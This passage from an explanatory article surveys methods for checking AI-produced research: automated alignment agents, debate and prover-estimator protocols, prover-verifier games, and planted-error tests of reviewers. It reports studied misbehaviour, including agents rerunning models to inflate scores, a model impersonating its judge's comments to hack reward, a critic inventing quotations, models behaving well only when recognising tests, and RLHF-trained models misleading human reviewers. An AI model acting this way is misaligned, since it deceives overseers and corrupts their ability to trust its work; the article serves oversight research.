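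According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the model treated with the leading method also scored better than the untreated model on the secret benchmark. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The researchers then applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger and ran automated audits with a tool called Petri. The improvements held on the larger models and in almost all of the Petri audits. The researchers had chosen the methods for these tests by their scores on the secret benchmark. As they acknowledge, the benchmark therefore served as validation data for that choice, and the Petri audits became the real test.

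The evidence about side effects is weaker. Anthropic's summary states that the agents' fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but Chen and colleagues say their check only rules out a collapse, and does not show that capability is unchanged. The study rejected a method only if a model became clearly worse after allowing for statistical error, so a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these falls could be due to chance, but the fall across all ten probably is not.

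The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each winning agent method was the best of about 150, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Their monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of those 39 attempts became a reported result.

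In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This training closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, the 65% is less convincing than a result on a test used only at the end.

### Research without a single score

In both Anthropic studies, people had already decided what to measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and let them choose the experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer match the data it was designed for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments.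 People who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their code could reproduce every reported result. The problems were in what the agents chose to test and what they concluded. On the second question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Rerunning every experiment could reproduce the numbers but would not support the conclusion.

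Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents tended to abandon attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Their main weaknesses were poor judgement about what would answer the question and a lack of creativity after their first ideas failed. They also did not start over when an approach was failing, left more than half of their model budget unused and forgot explicit instructions such as the page limit. GPT-5.6 Sol showed many of the same faults in a repeat of the second project, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

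This is a small study, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core research team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how the team designed the study and interpreted the failures. Still, readers can see for themselves that a few failed attempts do not show that success is impossible. Results can settle whether a particular detector works, but someone has to judge whether the experiments answer the larger question.

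### Experiments that machines designed

In physics, a calculation or an experiment can sometimes test a design that experts find baffling. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how Mario Krenn's group used a program called PyTheus to look for ways to entangle two photons that have never interacted. Entangled photons share a single quantum state, so measurements on them can be more strongly correlated than classical physics allows. The established method starts with two entangled pairs and makes a joint measurement on one photon from each, which leaves the other two entangled.

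PyTheus started with a general mathematical model of an optical experiment and adjusted its settings until the predicted output matched the desired state. The resulting design looked nothing like the established one, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. His group then checked it with a separate mathematical analysis and found that it should work.

A laboratory in Nanjing built the experiment. In *Entangling independent particles by path identity*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) report a standard test of entanglement in which classical correlations cannot produce a value above 2. They measured 2.27 ± 0.08, more than three standard errors above that limit. Krenn co-wrote the paper, so the confirmation is not fully independent of the designers. But the experiment tested real photons, whereas the earlier analysis could only show what the theory predicted. Krenn and Champion report that laboratories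 have run many machine-designed experiments.

Building a gravitational-wave detector is a much larger undertaking. Construction of the current American detectors began in 1994, and they detected their first wave in 2015. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) therefore tested machine-made designs in simulation. Their program adjusted a flexible arrangement of lasers and mirrors, and established software calculated how sensitive each version would be. To make the comparison fair, they also optimised the settings of Voyager, a next-generation detector designed by people. More than 50 machine-made designs still beat it, by a factor of up to about five.

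Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the program's first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". The simulation could still rank them, but the program exploited weaknesses in the score. The physicists calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies across each range. When they used fewer, the program produced designs with narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the frequencies they tested. This required no intent to cheat, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring designs will also keep those that exploit gaps in the score.

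The main comparisons also left out thermal noise, which comes from random thermal motion in the mirrors' coatings. When the physicists calculated it for their simplified designs, they found it unacceptably high where mirrors were very close together. They raised the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. A simulation tests a design only against the effects that someone has included, so it can miss problems that would affect a working detector.

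Krenn and colleagues expect this approach to succeed where there are very many possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined goal. Safety research rarely has such a simulator, because nobody can reliably calculate how a new AI system will behave across all the situations it may face.

### What to ask about a results-based test

Someone deciding whether to rely on a test can ask:

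- Did the researchers state the claim and the required result before running the test?
- Could the system see the test cases or receive scores on them while it was developing the method?
- Did the test cases come from a different source, put together in a different way, or were they only harder versions of the same thing?
- How many methods and runs did the researchers try, and did the winner succeed again from new random starting points?
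- Did the alternative method get comparable time and tuning?
- Has someone read the code to look for shortcuts and to confirm that it matches the description?
- What might have got worse, and how large a decline could the test have missed?
- Did the test cover the conditions in which people will use the method, including the size of the model?
- If the test was a simulation, what did it leave out?

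Even a test with good answers to all of these questions can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. Testers would need to run about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, while a million uses would produce about 100 failures. Testers can improve the odds by trying to provoke a failure, as the researchers who attacked KataGo did. But if they find none, they still do not know how often the system will fail in ordinary use.

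Harm may also appear only after the test ends. Chen and colleagues trained their small models for about 30 minutes and audited them in conversations of up to five turns. They warn that some failures may emerge only when an agent works for days, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Longer tests can catch some delayed failures, but they take more time and computing, so researchers can run fewer.

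A system that behaves differently when tested is harder still to assess. Suppose it would misbehave in 5% of real cases but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those. It will then misbehave in only 0.05% of tests, and 1,000 tests will probably reveal nothing. Running more of the same tests would give a more precise estimate of the 0.05%, not of the 5%. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested. This avoids making the problem worse, but a model that could already recognise the tests could still pass them.

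## Using AI systems to help people check

Some research conclusions cannot be settled by a proof or a test of results, so someone has to judge what the evidence supports. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, an agent concluded that no signal from inside a model would reveal a change in the model's input data.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge on their own. Most of these methods use AI systems to find the few points a conclusion depends on, so that a person can examine those instead of everything.

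### Asking an AI system for criticism

The simplest method is to have a second AI system look for specific flaws in the work, and a person check each one. This saves effort if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, but it assumes that the second system can find the flaws that matter. When criticising the agent's conclusion, for example, it might point out a promising signal that the agent had not tried, and a person could confirm the omission in minutes.

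*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The AI critics also reported flaws that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

It is only moderately reassuring when a critic finds no flaws in a paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one paper in five has a serious flaw, and that a critic finds 70% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. A paper in which the critic finds nothing still has about a 7% chance of a serious flaw.

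Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions. The stronger model, the solver, worked on programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its solution. Another copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. The weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only from the solver, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no clear difference.

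The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings where the critic did not help, it was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking after receiving a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but people can test both conditions on problems with known answers before they rely on a critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique was more efficient.

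### Splitting the work into parts

A person who cannot judge a long piece of research may be able to judge each part of it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes *factored cognition*, in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. *Iterated amplification* builds on this by training a model to imitate human judgement. The person then uses copies of the model to answer harder questions, and those answers train the next model.

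For an experiment, the parts to check might include whether the test data overlapped with the training data and whether the code computes the score that the paper describes. The method assumes that the parts cover everything that matters, that people judge each one correctly, and that they know how to combine the answers. Even if people misjudge only 1% of the parts, they will almost certainly misjudge at least one when a conclusion depends on 1,000 of them.

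Some parts may be as hard to judge as the whole. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an experiment on a *model organism*, which is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it. Part of a safety assessment would be deciding how much the experiment reveals about whether the next agent is scheming, and experts may disagree even after reading everything. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often it is in alignment research. People must also recombine the answers, which is difficult when the parts share assumptions.

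Bowkis and colleagues also suggest reducing the amount of research that people have to judge. One agent would write a few new papers to stand in for a large body of work. A second agent would read only those papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the first agent would be scored on how well the second one did. But if the original research rested on a false assumption, papers that condensed it accurately would probably repeat that assumption.

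### How debate can settle a million-step dispute

With debate, a person only has to check the part that two AI systems disagree about. The idea comes from *interactive proofs*, in which a checker with little computing power questions a powerful prover it does not trust. Suppose someone tells a colour-blind checker that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The checker hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks which happened. Someone who was bluffing would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering correctly ten times in a row. The checker can therefore become confident that the colours differ without being able to see the difference.

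*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using two AI systems with opposing interests as provers. The systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each system should learn that honesty is the best way to win.

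Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, agree on the starting value of a computation with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps but disagree about its result. A person could carry out any one step but not all of them.

1. Alice states the value that the computation has reached halfway, after 524,288 steps.
2. Bob accepts or rejects that value. If he accepts it, they agree about the middle and disagree about the end, so the dispute lies in the second half. If he rejects it, the dispute lies in the first half.
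3. Alice states the value in the middle of the disputed half, and Bob responds in the same way.

The disputed stretch shrinks to 1,024 steps after 10 rounds and to a single step after 20. Alice and Bob agree on the input to this step but disagree on its output. The person carries out the step and sees who is right.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, Bob can always find a half that begins with a correct value and ends with an incorrect one. If Alice is right and answers honestly throughout, Bob must eventually dispute a correct step. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round. Checking 20 random steps of the full record instead would find a single wrong step only about once in 52,000 attempts.

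The procedure depends on Bob knowing the correct value at each midpoint, so he must be able to do the computation himself. He must also want to expose Alice's mistake rather than go along with it. Irving and colleagues point out that the procedure works only if each step has only one possible outcome. If a step depended on a coin toss, Alice and Bob could claim different results and the person could not tell who was right.

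In theory, debate greatly extends what a weak judge can check. Suppose the judge can run only procedures whose running time grows as a fixed power of the question's length. A single system can then convince the judge whenever a short piece of evidence settles the question, as Cole's two factors did. With two ideal debaters, Alice can establish any claim of the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

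This means Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, for any reply x₁ from Bob, she has a response x₂, and so on until the judge's procedure H accepts her answer to question q. Such debates can settle every problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a game of limited length. But this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows H without error.

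The first experiment by Irving and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge. The classifier identified handwritten digits 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the classifier. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit. The players could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, whereas a debater arguing about research may misdescribe the evidence.

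Irving and colleagues also imagined two AI systems narrowing down a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long. If the proof is written as code, a proof assistant can now check it better than debate can. Debate is therefore most useful for arguments that nobody can formalise, but its assumptions are also hardest to meet for those arguments.

### When the last step is a matter of judgement

Suppose that Alice and Bob debate whether a new AI system is scheming. They narrow the dispute to whether an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model is evidence about the new system. No rule settles this question. If judges tend to overrate such experiments, narrowing the dispute this way will let their mistake decide the debate, and training may teach debaters to steer disputes toward questions that judges get wrong.

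Irving and colleagues recognised that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. People often judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, which psychologists call *belief bias*. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies that include using several judges, training them and identifying the kinds of question they judge unreliably.

One wrong step ruins a calculation, but a conclusion supported by ten pieces of weak evidence may hold even if one of them fails. In the second case, Bob could win by attacking a point that hardly matters. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its defender has overstated it. The judge must then decide whether, say, 60% confidence was too high, which people find difficult.

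*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions another assumption in this theory. An AI system's advantage over people may come less from faster computation than from facts it has learned about the world that people have not. However far a debate narrows the dispute, a person may be unable to work out such a fact and may have to run an experiment to check it.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

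Debate can also fail even when a person could easily judge the last step, because Bob may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this *obfuscated arguments problem* with prime numbers.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and no known method would find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of her ten claims is false, but Bob does not know which. If he picks a range at random, he will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

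A judge who trusted the quick test could end this debate at once. In research, Bob may have good reason to doubt an argument but no such test. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that obfuscated arguments had arisen naturally in debate experiments.

*Doubly-efficient debate*, introduced in 2023, addresses the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in a form that people could check, though the judge still checks only a small part. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. The drawback is the amount Alice has to write out. For a computer program, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Alice may be unable to do this for a conclusion she reached by recognising patterns in more data than anyone could read.

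In *prover–estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, and does not have to find the mistake. Alice then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong.

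With ten ranges, Bob can say that each has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Whichever range Alice chooses, his estimate will probably be wrong by only 0.1. If she hides the factor again in the next round, the error will be at most 0.01, so she gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

But Bob can also cast doubt on sound arguments by giving many small claims low probabilities. An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion changes little when those probabilities change slightly. More exactly, if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

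Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, and ρ is 4. But if an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong, ρ is 1,000. The protocol may reject such an argument even if it is correct, because it cannot reliably tell it from a false argument with the same structure. This is a safe way to fail, but it could exclude much of the long deductive reasoning that people would most like help with.

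The guarantee also weakens as the debate gets deeper. If Alice divides her claim through *d* levels, the theorem guarantees her an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1, so honesty may have only a small effect on training. The original preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and fixed the mistake.

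*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues this line of work with a new protocol. Its motivating case is a quantitative social science project that an AI agent has carried out, which is closer to the problem of checking alien science.

### What happened when people judged debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments on debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023 and 2024, researchers gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, and debate then worked better than a single adviser. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text rather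 than from better reasoning by the judge.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without giving the debaters a hidden text. They collected 507 human judgements on ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one of the statements and answered questions. The researchers also tried AI models as judges.

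| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| People | Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |

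The people who read debates improved, but they still chose the wrong one of two possible answers 42% of the time. The experiment shows that debate can correct false beliefs, but it doesn't show that debate makes laypeople reliable judges. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carries over to related points, but that increase could easily be due to chance. Results for AI judges varied between models and settings, so developers cannot assume that a weaker model will work as well as human judges.

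### Training debaters without teaching them to fool the judge

These experiments used debate to help a judge reach a decision. A developer can also train the systems on the judge's decisions, but the training then also rewards arguments that fool the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure results. In the version without debate, the model earned its reward by convincing the judge that its solution was right. It learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's or a critic's. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments less than a third of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60% of the way through. During training, the judge's written assessments also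 shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The solver no longer impersonated anyone. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on correct answers. The gain is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. That stability matters more for research than the gain, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

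The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply offset much of the harm. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

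In a separate trial, the model readily learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. A debater may therefore identify the right answer and still fail to persuade the judge. These trials all used problems with a single correct answer, and nobody yet knows whether the benefits extend to research conclusions that call for judgement.

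### Training a researcher to write work that others can follow

Developers can also train the AI researcher to write work that a weaker checker can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first measured what happens without such training by rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

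A *prover–verifier game* also rewards clarity. Researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a larger model, the prover, by rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in a helpful role and with incorrect solutions in a sneaky role. They added both kinds of solution to the verifier's training data and repeated the process.

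Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, even though no human had taken part in the training. The sneaky solutions also became subtler. In one, the only mistake was in translating the problem's words into an equation. A pilot study suggested that people found the later sneaky solutions harder to catch, but the researchers warn that its design had flaws.

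The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. They tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve each problem and another rewrite the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of the answers right and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their own version of the ordinary game. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewriter also kept the solver's wrong answers, about 43% of the total, so a reader could receive a clearer argument for a false conclusion.

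Both experiments needed correct answers for training. Open research questions have no known answers, so developers would have to train models on solved problems and hope that they also wrote clearly about unsolved ones. A model's written reasoning can also help a checker because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, current models often state bad intentions there. But this reasoning becomes less dependable if training for correct answers makes it harder to read.

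### Oversight of much stronger systems

All of these methods become less reliable as the system under review becomes more capable than its judge. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this in four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a contest over code with hidden backdoors, and a war game. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher has an expected score of about 91%. Debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at a given rating gap, but success became less likely in all four games as the other system grew stronger.

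Engels and colleagues studied *nested* oversight, in which each system helps oversee a slightly stronger one. Smaller capability gaps between systems make each stage more likely to succeed, but they also require more stages, and oversight can fail at any of them.

In the critique experiments, the judge benefited when the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting mistakes. More capable models may therefore be better critics, but their own work may also be harder to check. Whether checking becomes easier or harder overall probably depends on whether critics can turn what they know into claims that the judge can confirm.

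### When the checker shares the researcher's blind spots

Debate gives two systems opposite goals, but they can still have the same knowledge. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, the same model argued both sides. If training has left that model with a false belief, neither side is likely to challenge it, and the judge may take their agreement as confirmation.

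Some indirect evidence suggests that a check is weaker when the checker resembles the system it checks. Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over successive rounds. They suspect that the sneaky prover could more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though poorly chosen training settings might also explain the result. Verifiers between about a sixtieth and a thousandth of the prover's size worked better, and even smaller ones made training unstable. However, a difference in size alone does not make a verifier independent, and all of these models belonged to the GPT-4 family.

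When checkers share a blind spot with the researcher, adding another checker helps little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of an AI researcher's papers contain a serious error and that a checker misses 20% of serious errors. If checkers miss errors independently, one checker leaves errors in 2% of the papers and a second reduces this to 0.4%. Now suppose that half of the errors come from a false belief that every checker shares, so every checker misses those errors and 20% of the rest. One checker then leaves errors in 6% of the papers, and a second reduces this only to 5.2%. Testers who had planted only errors unrelated to that belief would still report that each checker missed 20%.

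Using another company's model as the checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the researcher model. Developers train on much of the same public text, and the two models may also have learned from similar human reviewers. To look for shared blind spots, people can collect the researcher model's past errors that later experiments or outside experts revealed, and count how many the checker misses. They can also have the checker examine the data and code before it reads the researcher model's interpretation.

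Using checkers that differ from one another may also protect a correct minority view. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges discuss their answers, judges in the minority often gave up a right answer, and did so more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed when the judges on a panel differed from one another.

A checker can go beyond what it learned in training by running the code, repeating a measurement or passing part of an argument to a proof assistant. If the checker finds an input on which a program fails, a person can confirm the failure by running the program on that input, without having to trust the checker.

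## Measuring whether human review still catches errors

Most of these checks end with a person who approves or rejects the result. The approval is informative only if that person would have noticed any faults, and developers can measure how often reviewers notice them.

Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 results, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct one. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong results, they accept 920, of which 20 (2.2%) are wrong. Now suppose training has removed the errors people easily notice, but the systems still get 100 results wrong in subtler ways. If reviewers catch only 30% of these, they accept 970 results, of which 70 (7.2%) are wrong.

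If reviewers catch fewer errors, their rejection rate can fall from 8% to 3% even though just as many results are wrong. Thirty rejections would mean about 38 errors if reviewers catch 80% of them, but 100 if they catch 30%. Measuring the catch rate requires a separate test in which someone other than the reviewer already knows what is wrong.

### Planting errors

The most direct test is to insert errors into finished papers and count how many the reviewers find. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* used this test with junior doctors. The researchers chose papers several years old, which the doctors were unlikely to have read, and added ten errors of statistics or method to each, with permission from the journal and the original authors.

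It is hard to invent errors that test reviewers well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the first set was so obvious that the AI models found nearly all of them. Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as changing it. For instance, he removed the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

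Tests that plant errors in papers also need unaltered papers, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every planted error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave each AI reviewer one unaltered copy of a paper and three altered ones. The researchers usually planted only four errors in an altered copy, one each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general content, because a paper full of mistakes would be unrealistic. They graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant.

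A developer testing its own staff should send altered papers through the ordinary queue. It should tell reviewers that such tests happen but not which papers are altered, because they would read those papers more carefully than usual.

Reviewers who catch every planted error in a test may still miss similar errors later. Suppose they catch all 40 planted errors. If *m* is the share of such errors they would miss in the long run, their chance of catching all 40 is (1 − *m*)⁴⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 7%, so the test rules out only miss rates above about 7% at 95% confidence.

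| Errors planted | Errors missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the test (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 40 | 0 | 7% |
| 40 | 2 | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The calculation treats each error as a separate trial. Forty errors in four papers, all read by the same reviewer, are weaker evidence than 40 errors spread over many papers and reviewers. The limit applies only to errors similar to the planted ones.

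Human reviewers miss many errors when tested. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a test in which more than 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* received medical papers with nine major errors added. On average, they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

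Training reviewers has not helped much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the results varied widely. A checklist may work better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, novices given an online checklist and a short course correctly judged 6.4 of nine features of a clinical trial report, compared with 5.0 for the journals' usual process.

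It would therefore be unfair to expect reviewers of AI research to catch every error. A developer could measure the share of errors its reviewers catch now, while they can still follow most of the work, and repeat the test with each new generation of AI systems.

### Judging work when someone else knows the answer

Planted errors test whether reviewers notice a definite mistake. Bowkis and colleagues also propose tests of harder judgements. In one, a non-expert judges work on a question that an expert can answer reliably. Researchers call this arrangement *sandwiching*, because the AI system's ability lies between the non-expert's and the expert's. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains, the non-expert supervises the system using the method the researchers want to test. The researchers then compare the outcome with what expert supervision would achieve.

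These tests can show whether people are checking the system or only deferring to it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked non-specialists to judge answers from GPT-4, which the participants knew was usually but not always right. Neither of the two aids the researchers tried gave an overall advantage. In one experiment, participants could check the answers online, and they grew more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

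Overall accuracy can hide this deference. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Someone who always agreed with it would score 75% and catch no errors. Someone who rejected half of the wrong answers and a fifth of the right ones would score only 72.5%, but would be far more useful as a safeguard. Testers should therefore report people's accuracy on the system's wrong answers separately. One of the aids did help on that measure, as people were more accurate on GPT-4's wrong answers after reading its arguments for both possible answers.

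Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known 2022 experiment in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both people alone and the assistant alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. The researchers suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they did not. Or people may have asked more about the questions they found hardest. If the researchers are right, the advantage of pairing people with an assistant will shrink as AI systems acquire more of their reviewers' knowledge.

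Sandwiching only works on questions that an expert can answer, because the testers need that expert to check the results. A method that helps laypeople judge chemistry problems may not help chemists judge problems too hard for any chemist.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using finished research whose results appeared after the AI system's training data ended. The system works on the same question, and reviewers who do not know the outcome judge its work. Testers can compare the reviewers' verdicts with the known result. They can also try different review methods and combinations of people and agents. This test has a large advantage over planting errors, because the errors are the system's own.

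But suitable projects are scarce, and an agent with internet access may find the published answer. The published answer may also be wrong, and reviewers would then be marked wrong for accepting a correct result. Using unpublished papers, as Kirgis and colleagues did, keeps the answer off the internet, but a test of human review would also need graders who did not know the original findings.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

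Human approval of a model's answers can rise much more than their accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with scores designed to imitate human judgements. People approved of the models' answers more often after the training than before, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were barely more accurate.

The people had become worse at spotting errors. On questions about a long passage, they accepted 41% of the wrong answers before one version of the training and 65% after it. On programming problems, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

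The programming task shows how this happened. In a pilot study, reviewers typically tried only two or three simple tests on each program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Although nobody had instructed it to mislead anyone, the model learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed others. Its programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

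The reviewers had three minutes for a passage thousands of words long and ten minutes for a program, and the models were tiny by current standards. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about how a specialist would do with a week to review a paper. But the same effect could occur wherever training rewards models for getting approval from reviewers with predictable weaknesses.

Newer studies have found similar problems when the reviewer is another AI system. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model that learned to win approval by imitating its judge's comments. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment that tested several deliberate attacks on AI reviewers, the most successful of which got 82% of fabricated papers accepted. It also cites evidence that rewording a paper without changing its content can change its score. How often current models mislead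 human experts is still unknown.

Good writing used to help a hurried reviewer decide what deserved attention. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. A reviewer who still relies on writing quality may scrutinise a flawed but well-written AI paper less than a clumsily written human one.

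### How well reviewers find errors in AI-written papers

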